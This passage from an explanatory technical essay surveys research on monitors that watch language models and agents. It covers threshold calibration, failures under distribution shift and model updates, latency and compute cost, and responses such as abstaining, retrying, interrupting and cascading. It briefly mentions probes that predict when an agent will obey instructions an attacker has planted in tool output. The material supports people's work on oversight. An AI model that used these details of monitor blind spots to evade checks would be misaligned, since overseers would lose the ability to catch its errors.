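The AgentDojo results also show that a certified threshold can fail. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the rate on test data was 18.7% for a probe on the last token and 20% for the combined monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had only about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms. The agent and its settings were the same, but the test used different user tasks than calibration.

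For the web-browsing agent, Gao had 23 independent error-free cases for calibration, too few to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which gave it a false-alarm rate of zero but meant it caught no errors.

Adding hidden states to the text-based monitor helped in the first two tasks, and by more than AUROC suggested. For high-stakes requests, AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957, but the hit rate at the 5% budget rose from 38% to 64%. For refusals, the hit rate rose from 61% to 72%. In AgentDojo, hidden states brought no improvement.

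The study is too limited to show that such monitors fail in general, and Gao does not claim that it does. The agents were small, and the four tasks differ too much to average their results. None of the tasks tests whether a model's answer to a factual question is right. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two tasks, and the other two fell short of their planned sample sizes, with 38 unsafe AgentDojo cases instead of 40 and 28 error-free web test cases instead of 29.

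### Conformal risk control

A less demanding way to set the threshold is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It keeps the false-alarm rate within a target on average. Suppose the operator has $n$ error-free cases, and $k$ of them score above a proposed threshold. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

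The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as a false alarm too. With 99 cases and a 5% target, $k$ can be at most 4. The next case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

The method can work with as few as 19 cases, since 1/20 is 5%. But the guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator could have drawn, and some samples give a worse threshold. By the earlier calculation, the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of being too low a threshold. With 59 cases, that risk falls to 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) recommends the stricter kind of guarantee when a single violation would do serious harm and there are enough cases to calibrate it.

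Conformal risk control can also limit other losses, such as the share of errors the monitor misses, as long as moving the threshold one way never increases the loss. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold never adds a false alarm. The error rate among the answers a system delivers may not meet it, since a stricter monitor can withhold more right answers than wrong ones. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) handles this by testing thresholds in order from the strictest and stopping at the first one that fails.

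Neither approach can make up for a weak signal. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B's solutions to math problems, using either scores from a separate model that checks each step or Mistral's own token probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the separate model's scores caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

A weak model also limits what a threshold can achieve. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and the operator wants at most a share α of its delivered answers to be wrong, Kotte shows that the system must withhold at least

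$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% to reach a 10% error rate, even with a perfect detector that withholds only wrong answers. An imperfect one has to withhold more.

### When the cases change

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The 59-case calculation needs the stronger condition that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Both conditions fail if users start asking different kinds of questions.

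Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Calibrating on the same number of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small calibration sample was not the cause.

Recalibrating on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back towards 5% but lowered the hit rate. A linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of the attempts at the old threshold and 71% at the new one. The original hit rate was therefore high partly because the old threshold allowed too many false alarms.

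Error detectors have the same difficulty. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers chose a threshold on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to three others. The best method, which uses the probabilities of the generated tokens, reached an average balanced accuracy of 69%, and semantic entropy reached 64%.

A change in the error rate can also make an old threshold unsuitable. *HalluScan* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on common-sense ones. Thresholds set in areas with many hallucinations worked well in similar areas, but on common-sense questions they scored only 0.06 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and hit rate. Part of that drop comes from how precision is calculated, because most alarms are false when errors are this rare. The false-alarm rate need not change if the detector still scores correct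 answers the same way.

Kotte moved conformal thresholds to a new data set where the model's error rate was above the target, and they failed to keep errors within it in 14 of 16 cases. An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold as it learns whether delivered answers were right, failed just as often. It worked much better when the questions changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in one test. But it needs quick feedback on whether answers were right, which many systems don't get.

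When the data shift, more cautious thresholds make a system less likely to exceed its error limit, but it also answers fewer questions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares a standard conformal rule, which does not certify the error rate, with a stricter method that tests each threshold. In 27 tests with shifted data, the error rate among delivered answers exceeded the 10% limit 9 times under the standard rule and 3 times under the stricter method. The system answered about 74% of the questions under the standard rule and 56% under the stricter method.

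### When the model changes

Small studies found that ErrP classifiers still worked months after calibration, but a developer can change a language model's weights overnight. The same prompt then produces different hidden states, and a probe that hasn't been retrained may misclassify them.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged, at six layers, after twelve kinds of update.

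Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests. Fine-tuning left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70 in about one test in seven. The probes for personal information degraded most, and those for refusals degraded least.

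Hit rates at strict thresholds fell more than AUROC did. For high-stakes requests, the median fall across all updates was only 0.014 in AUROC but about 12 percentage points in hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Those hit rates assume the threshold is reset after each update to keep that false-alarm rate. An operator who kept the old threshold could also see the false-alarm rate change.

The information usually remained in the hidden states. In a sample of affected cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a transformation from the new hidden states to the old ones so that the original probe works on them. This repaired all 111 stale probes tested, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above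 0.70. An operator would still need to check the threshold on new error-free cases, because restoring the ranking does not guarantee the old false-alarm rate.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to make the probe less dependent on one version of a model. They describe each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of several hundred fixed reference examples. After an update, the operator runs those examples through the new model and measures the angles again, without collecting new labels. In their tests, probes built this way held up better after model updates than standard probes. The probes could also work on a different model, keeping on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Some transfers failed even though the new model's hidden states still contained the information the probes needed.

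Both studies used fairly small models, and Duan's probes detect types of request, not wrong answers. Updates complicate error probes further because they can change which questions the model gets wrong as well as how its hidden states represent them.

An operator can notice some of these failures by counting alarms. When errors are rare, most alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate closely follows the false-alarm rate. In the example with 10,000 actions, the monitor raises an alarm on 5.7% of them. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the alarm rate would rise to 10.6%, which is easy to notice. If the hit rate instead fell by half, from 72% to 36%, the alarm rate would drop only to 5.3%. The operator would need to test the monitor on a new set of known errors to detect that loss.

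## When the signal arrives and what reading it costs

A correct alarm can still come too late to prevent anything, depending on how long it takes for the signal to appear, for the monitor to decode it, and for the response to take effect.

| Delay | Brain-computer interface | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Until the signal exists | 200 to 450 ms after the user sees the wrong step | Anywhere from before the first token to after the whole answer |
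| Until the monitor has decoded it | The decoder waits for the rest of the wave, often until 400 to 800 ms after the step | Usually a few milliseconds once the hidden state exists |
| Until the response takes effect | Almost none to move a cursor back, a whole new selection to retype a letter | Almost none to stop the text, seconds for a second attempt, often minutes for a person |

A faster computer would barely shorten the EEG delays, because the monitor has to wait for the user's brain to respond. An interaction ErrP also can't precede the action, since the user has to see the action first. An interface can instead show a preview of each command, so that the ErrP can arrive before the command is carried out. Implanted electrodes can also allow an earlier warning, because motor cortex activity can change before the cursor goes wrong.

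With a language model, most of the delay comes from generating text. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 100-token answer takes 2.5 seconds, and a probe can read the hidden states at any point during that time.

### Before the first token

The earliest reading comes at the end of the prompt. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for three small models on four sets of questions. Using only the question, the detectors predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87. Including the answer raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.04 on average. The improvement was gradual, and on difficult exam questions AUROC rose by 0.049 between the first 5% of the answer and the full answer.

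Reading the signal early lets the system check the question while the model starts to answer. According to Bhatnagar and colleagues, if the detector flags the question, the system can switch to a stronger model after losing less than one token's generation time. If the system checked the finished answer instead, it would lose the time spent generating the whole answer.

For agents, the same position can show whether a task requires a tool, such as a search engine. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

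The details of a tool call become predictable later than the choice of tool. *SPORK* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B had to write its next tool call before reasoning. On a set of general assistant tasks, 98.3% of these early calls named the tool the model would eventually use, but only 7.6% matched the eventual call in every detail. The match rate for details rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. An early monitor might therefore detect that an agent is about to make a payment, but it couldn't reliably check the amount.

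### At the first wrong token

A long answer can be mostly right, so a monitor has to find where it goes wrong. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this with the marked passages in RAGTruth, measuring the uncertainty of four language models at every token. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens in the same passage.

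A likely reason is that the first wrong token makes the next ones predictable. If a model invents an author called Margaret Ellison, many names are possible at "Margaret", but few endings fit after "Elli". A monitor that uses the model's output probabilities may therefore get only one good reading per error, much as an EEG monitor gets one error potential per mistake. Errors were also much easier to detect in some responses than in others. Snel and Oh suggest hidden states might give a stronger signal, but they tested only output probabilities.

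Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens pass between the start of an error and the alarm. The standard method for detecting such a change, called CUSUM, adds up evidence from token to token:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the monitor's reading at token $t$, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of that reading in unsupported and supported text. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ passes a threshold. $S_t$ can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of supported text doesn't delay the alarm when an error begins.

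For strict thresholds, theory gives an approximate minimum for the average delay:

$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where γ is the average number of supported tokens between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence from each unsupported token. Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 for RAGTruth. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Real detectors were much slower. At that false-alarm rate, the fastest took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the errors. A linear classifier took 30.8 tokens and caught 31%. Unsupported passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even the fastest detector often raised its alarm after the passage had ended. The false-alarm rate was also lenient, allowing roughly one false alarm in an error-free response of average length, about 120 tokens.

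Itkin's detectors used the text and token probabilities. Most of their excess delay arose because they extracted little evidence from each token, and Itkin suggests that hidden states might provide more. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, used changes in the hidden state from layer to layer and reports an alarm 1.2 tokens after an error begins. These results don't establish that using hidden states makes detection ten times faster, because the two studies used different data and Badu does not report how often the alarm would interrupt a correct answer. Lowering the alarm threshold speeds up detection but also causes more false alarms.

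Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give stronger evidence for hidden states in long answers. They had a language model with web search mark the names, dates and citations in thousands of responses as supported or not, then trained probes to score every token. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms |
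|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small trained changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The hit rates also don't measure how soon the alarm comes. Each name or date received the highest score of any of its tokens, so an alarm on the last token counted as much as one on the first. The false-alarm rate applies to each name or date separately, so an answer with 20 correct ones would get two false alarms on average. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower on finding the exact token, which is harder than judging a whole response.

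### After the answer and around a tool call

The hidden state just after an answer comes too late to stop the model from writing the answer, but it is available before anyone has to act on the answer. For an agent, the equivalent point is after it has written a tool call and before the software runs the call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes linear probes that use the last token of the call to predict whether the call is correct.

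A monitor can also take a reading when a tool returns its result. Gao's probe did this to predict whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and includes a similar monitor among the add-on's examples.

Waiting until an agent has finished its task can make errors harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a test that planted 346 false statements in a chain of four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. GPT-4o, used as a checker, detected 72.0% of them in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. The checker read text, so the figures may differ for a monitor that reads hidden states.

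### The cost of a reading

A monitor has to copy the hidden state and then run the probe. Gao timed the copying on a model with 7 billion parameters. Copying one layer's hidden states added no measurable delay to a single request, whose forward pass (one run through the model's layers) took about 26 milliseconds. With eight requests at once, it added 0.067%.

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that their five probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to check a finished answer that had taken 4.33 seconds to generate. The check adds at most about 0.15% to the generation time.

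Running a probe after every token could slow generation much more. If the probe added 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to each 26-millisecond pass, generation would take 5% to 26% longer. A linear probe avoids this delay because it needs only about 4,000 multiplications for a model of this size, compared with roughly 7 billion for the model to process one token.

Methods that sample several answers are far more expensive:

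| Method | Added time | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one layer, single request (Gao) | None measurable | 26 ms per pass |
| Probe on a finished answer (Salehmohamed and colleagues) | 1.3–6.7 ms | 4.33 s per answer |
| Layer-to-layer detector at every token (Badu) | 0.3 ms | 24.1 ms per token |
| Semantic entropy from five answers (Badu) | 96.4 ms | 24.1 ms per token |

Generating the five answers in parallel would shorten the wait but not remove the extra computation. In Badu's test, semantic entropy, which needs the extra answers, was no more accurate than the hidden-state detector (AUROC 0.741 versus 0.755).

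A separate safety model also takes up memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small language model with built-in probes used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes. Adding a separate model to screen prompts raised the total to between 8.0 and 22.8 gigabytes.

Keeping a probe's overhead low is harder on a busy server. To save time, serving software often records a sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU) and replays it for each token. A badly designed monitor prevents this replay. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of vLLM Hook that made the GPU stop and copy every layer's hidden states to main memory. Each token took five to eight times as long, even at one request per second. Their own system copies the data in the background and added about 6% overhead under moderate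 load. Ko and colleagues have since redesigned vLLM Hook to keep the recorded sequences, and report only a small slowdown.

*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) shows that a monitor can appear to have little overhead because it isn't working. Its probes, which track the model's stored attention data, at first cut the server's output by 52.8%. The slowdown disappeared when the probes were set to run on only one call in 64, but only because they had stopped collecting data. The software decided whether to run them while recording the sequence, so the replayed sequence contained no probes. Using fewer probes, each doing less work, eventually reduced the loss to 2.26%.

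### Holding a payment

A late signal is good enough if the system can undo the action, as with a cursor step or an unsent draft. If the action is irreversible, the signal must arrive beforehand, or software must hold the action until the check is complete.

Suppose an agent has to find an invoice for €480 in a mailbox and pay it. A monitor has four chances to check:

| Moment | What the monitor can check | Can it still stop the payment? |
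|---|---|---|
| The agent has received the request | Whether the task is likely to go wrong | Yes |
| The mailbox has returned the invoice | Whether the agent is likely to follow instructions planted in it | Yes |
| The agent has written the payment call | The recipient and amount | Only if the software holds the call |
| The bank has sent the money | Whether the result looks wrong | No |

The third check is the most specific because the agent has now fixed the recipient and amount. Without a hold, the software would run the call as soon as the agent finished writing it. If the probe takes 7 milliseconds, nobody will notice the pause unless it raises an alarm, but then the payment has to wait for a person, which might take ten minutes.

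Suppose the payments have the same error rate and monitor as the earlier example, in which 567 of an agent's 10,000 actions raised an alarm. If each alarm holds a payment for ten minutes, the average wait across all payments is 34 seconds. The hold gives time to stop a flagged payment, but the 28 wrong payments that the monitor misses would still go out after 7 milliseconds.

A hold also makes the probe's speed less important. If a payment can wait several seconds, the developer has time to sample several answers or ask a second model, which may be worthwhile when attackers are involved. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports that probes trained on normal tool use did not consistently beat token probabilities or agreement between samples under attack. For one model and type of attack, all the simpler measures did better than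 the probes.

### When the user is already reading

Chat services usually stream an answer, displaying each word as the model generates it. At 24 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes 7.2 seconds. Someone who reads four words a second will have read about 29 words by then, so a check on the finished answer can correct an error in the first sentence only after the user has seen it.

A service can give a monitor more time by displaying the text slightly late. Holding back the latest 12 tokens would delay the first words by about 0.3 seconds, and the rest would then appear at normal speed. An alarm within 12 tokens after an error would stop the text before the error reached the screen. But the fastest of Itkin's detectors took 11.5 tokens on average, so some of its alarms would come too late, and it missed about three-quarters of the errors. Holding back a full sentence or paragraph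 would allow for slower alarms. Holding back the whole answer would allow a check at the end, but the user would see no text for 7.2 seconds.

Users already wait while a reasoning model works through a problem, and a monitor can use that time. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes tracking errors at every step of the reasoning, before the final answer. *SecReason* (2026) describes a monitor that scans the code a model drafts while reasoning. When one of its rules detects a security flaw, the monitor inserts a warning into the reasoning so that the model can repair the draft before the user receives it. The rules examine the code, but a hidden-state probe could trigger a warning at the same point.

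## Abstaining, retrying and escalating after an alarm

After an alarm, a language-model system can withhold the answer, try again, or pass the case to a stronger checker or a person. If the alarm is false, abstaining withholds a correct answer, retrying may replace it with a wrong one, and escalating wastes time on an unneeded check.

### When to abstain

The right time to abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining is worth 0. If an answer is right with probability $q$, giving it is worth $q - c(1-q)$ on average, so the system should answer only if

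$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, the system should abstain when its answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. With no penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess.

Models often answer questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their unanswerable questions had no definite answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing. Just before the first word of each reply, the researchers calculated a margin from the model's logits:

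$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest logit of any token that begins a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit of any other token. A positive margin favours answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had useful information about which was which. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

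To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues looked at which parts of each model produced the margin. Each layer's attention heads and MLP, its main components, add vectors to the hidden state, so the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. The researchers gave each component a gate that could scale its output down to zero, then adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. At the same time, they pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The gates moved with the push unless their components affected the decision.

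Only about 5% of the components mattered in the median model. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. For example, earlier layers might add 5 to the margin and later ones subtract 3, so the margin is still 2 and the model gives an answer it should have withheld.

Multiplying the late components' output by up to three cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Moving an alarm threshold involves much the same trade-off. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the output was multiplied by 1,000.

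A small classifier that read the contributions of the selected components separately did better. The table gives averages for the ten models on test questions:

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 0.78 | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 55% |
| Classifier on randomly chosen other components | 0.76 | 69% |
| Existing detector that reads full hidden states | 0.84 | 79% |
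| Classifier on the selected components | 0.86 | 81% |

The classifier improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the margin. An ordinary hidden-state detector also provided most of that gain, so a developer would not need to find the components first.

The improvement came mainly from answering more of the answerable questions, with false abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test set had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which would fit the reported error rates, the models still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from about 30%.

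The classifier also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions that it had not been trained on. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birthplace for Barack Obama. In these cases, nothing about the question is a reason to abstain.

### When abstention removes good output

Abstaining too often can seriously harm speech recognition. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, often produces sentences when the audio contains only silence, noise or music. It has a reserved token for ending the transcript, and the token's score differs between speech and other sounds, but usually not by enough to prevent the invented text. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) retrained the weights that produce this score and tested the result on 300 clips with speech and 300 without.

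The share of clips without speech for which Whisper invented text fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. However, the number of real words it left out rose from 1.58 to 33.05 per minute of speech. It returned no text for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of clips with accented speech and 42.7% of very noisy ones.

Adding a constant to the token's score was a milder change. It cut invented words from 32.5 to 10.1 per minute of speechless audio and raised deleted words from 1.6 to 17.6 per minute of speech. If a deleted word counts κ times as much as an invented one, the change is worthwhile only when

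$$10.1 + 17.6\kappa < 32.5 + 1.6\kappa$$

which means κ must be below 1.4. The weight also has to reflect how much speech the recordings contain, so for recordings that are mostly speech the change would probably do more harm than good.

Translation models had the same difficulty. When Borodin and colleagues made it easier for two of them to return nothing, the models produced less text from empty or meaningless input, but they translated real sentences less well. For one model, the share of meaningless inputs that produced output fell from 27.5% to 1.0%, and a standard quality score for translations of real sentences fell from 83.4 to 80.9.

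The signal was good enough for a better result. In an earlier test on Whisper, a separate classifier using the model's hidden states removed all the invented text while rejecting at most 10% of speech clips. Retraining the token's weights removed nearly as much invented text but silenced 67.7% of the speech clips. The researchers had used these clips while developing their methods, so the figures may be optimistic, but the gap is large.

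### When a second attempt helps

Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $s$ the monitor's hit rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Retrying every flagged answer changes accuracy by

$$(1-p)sr - pfd$$

where $r$ is the probability that a retry corrects a flagged wrong answer and $d$ is the probability that it spoils a flagged right one. A speller that switches to its second guess always spoils a right letter, so $d$ is 1 and the formula becomes the one for replacing a command. A language model may give the same right answer again, which makes retries less risky.

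Suppose a monitor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a retry corrects a third of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a fifth of the flagged right ones. For every 100 questions, a model that starts at 75% accuracy gains 5 right answers and loses 1.5. A model that starts at 95% gains 1 and loses 1.9. Retrying loses more right answers than it gains once the starting accuracy exceeds about 91%.

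A retry also needs a source of variation, because greedy decoding produces the same answer to the same prompt. Random sampling can produce a different answer, but this helps only if the monitor can distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same question.

Suppose a model gets a hard question right on 30% of attempts, and the monitor flags every attempt because it detects that the question is hard. Out of 100 attempts, retrying would correct 21 of the 70 wrong answers (30%) and replace 21 of the 30 right answers with wrong ones (70%), so accuracy would stay at 30%. If the monitor instead flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, retrying would correct about 17 answers and make about 4 wrong, raising accuracy to about 43%.

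Monitors may often detect that a task is difficult rather than that the attempt is failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a programming task, before the agent starts work. Its AUROC of 0.841 is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent closely. A monitor that detects only difficulty can still help decide when to abstain or use a stronger model, but its alarm is not a reason to repeat the same attempt.

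Even with such a monitor, a retry can help if it adds new reasoning or information. The medical-question system asks the model to reason step by step on its second attempt, and an agent could look up a document. Choosing which answers to retry remains hard, because Gemma's hidden states barely predicted which of its corrections would succeed.

### Interrupting an agent

A false alarm can do more harm when an agent is in the middle of a task, because an interruption can derail work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small language model that read the record of an agent's actions and predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

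The researchers tried both responses with and without adjusting the predicted probabilities, which gave four versions. They used questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed:

| Tasks | Agent | Without interruptions | With interruptions, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
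| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved results on the first two sets of tasks, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on both. Interruptions helped slightly on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

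Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. After an action was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search. This caused more alarms until the system had used all three interruptions allowed per task.

Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with two rates. The recovery rate $R$ is the share of failing tasks that succeed with interruptions, and the disruption rate $D$ is the share of successful tasks that then fail. If the agent fails on a share $\phi$ of tasks without help, interruptions raise the success rate only if

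$$\phi R > (1-\phi)D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \phi > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

In a trial with Qwen on 50 household tasks, $R$ was about 12% and $D$ about 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed on more than 82% of tasks. It failed on about 89%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, and the best version in the trial gained 4.7. A developer can run a similar trial before switching a monitor on.

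Better timing of the alarms would have helped only a little. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 49% with random interruptions as frequent as the monitor's, 51% with the monitor at its usual threshold, and 54% with the monitor at its best threshold. Without interruptions, it was 57%. One possible reason is that the high AUROC partly reflects task difficulty, since the 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks.

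Even with perfect prediction, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Comparing finished runs avoids disrupting them, but it doubles the computation and requires a monitor that can identify the better run. It also works only if the system can undo any effects of the first run.

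These were simple interventions tested on small sets of tasks, with only 30 in GAIA. The monitor also used text instead of hidden states. A more specific correction might disrupt the agent less, but the trade-off between recovery and disruption applies to any monitor that interrupts a task, whatever signal it uses.

### Robots that fall behind schedule

Robots can also fail partway through a task. Some now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues trained a linear probe on one such model's hidden states to estimate how much of a task remained (*Progress Probes P²*, 2026). They used only successful runs and labelled each moment with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

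The monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain by that time:

$$\text{score}(t) = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's estimate at time $t$, and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

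In simulation, the monitor separated 300 failed runs from 300 successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. A competing monitor, trained on failures as well as successes, reached 0.930. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 milliseconds for a separate 4-billion-parameter model that judged progress from video.

But many of its alarms came late. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor had caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run, 54% by three-quarters of the way through and 64% by the end.

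On a real robot arm, the AUROC for recognising failure at each moment varied by task. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78, although the six task scores in their table average 0.72. The individual scores are unreliable because each task had only ten failed runs, and the coffee-bean score rose to 0.84 when that task was left out of the training data.

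Spilled beans may be hard to detect because they occupy a small part of the image and can fall even when the robot moves normally. A monitor that detects delays would also miss a spill if the robot stayed on schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the monitor recognised failures but did not test whether stopping the robot improved the outcome. A robot that starts over after each alarm would probably need fewer false alarms, since *RESCUE* put the break-even false-alarm rate for starting over at about 1% or lower.

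### How a cascade works

Escalation lets a system use an imprecise monitor that needs little compute without acting directly on its alarms. A probe first scores every case. Cases below its threshold go through, and the rest go to a more compute-intensive checker, usually another language model. The system then withholds or sends to a person only the cases that the checker also flags.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per case as

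$$C = C_1 + e\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the probe, $C_2$ the cost of the checker and $e$ the share of cases that the probe escalates. In their illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, and a fairly large checker costs 25%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. The probe has a lenient threshold, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The checker flags 80% of the wrong actions it receives and 5% of the right ones:

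| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Escalated by the probe | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Flagged by the checker | 72 | about 50 | about 122 |

The cascade's overall hit rate is 72%, the same as the single monitor's in the earlier example with 10,000 actions. But it raises about 122 alarms instead of 567, and 59% of them are real instead of 13%. The probe escalates 10.8% of the actions, so the cascade costs 0.1% + 0.108 × 25%, or 2.8%, of the cost of running the agent. Sending every action to the checker would cost 25%.

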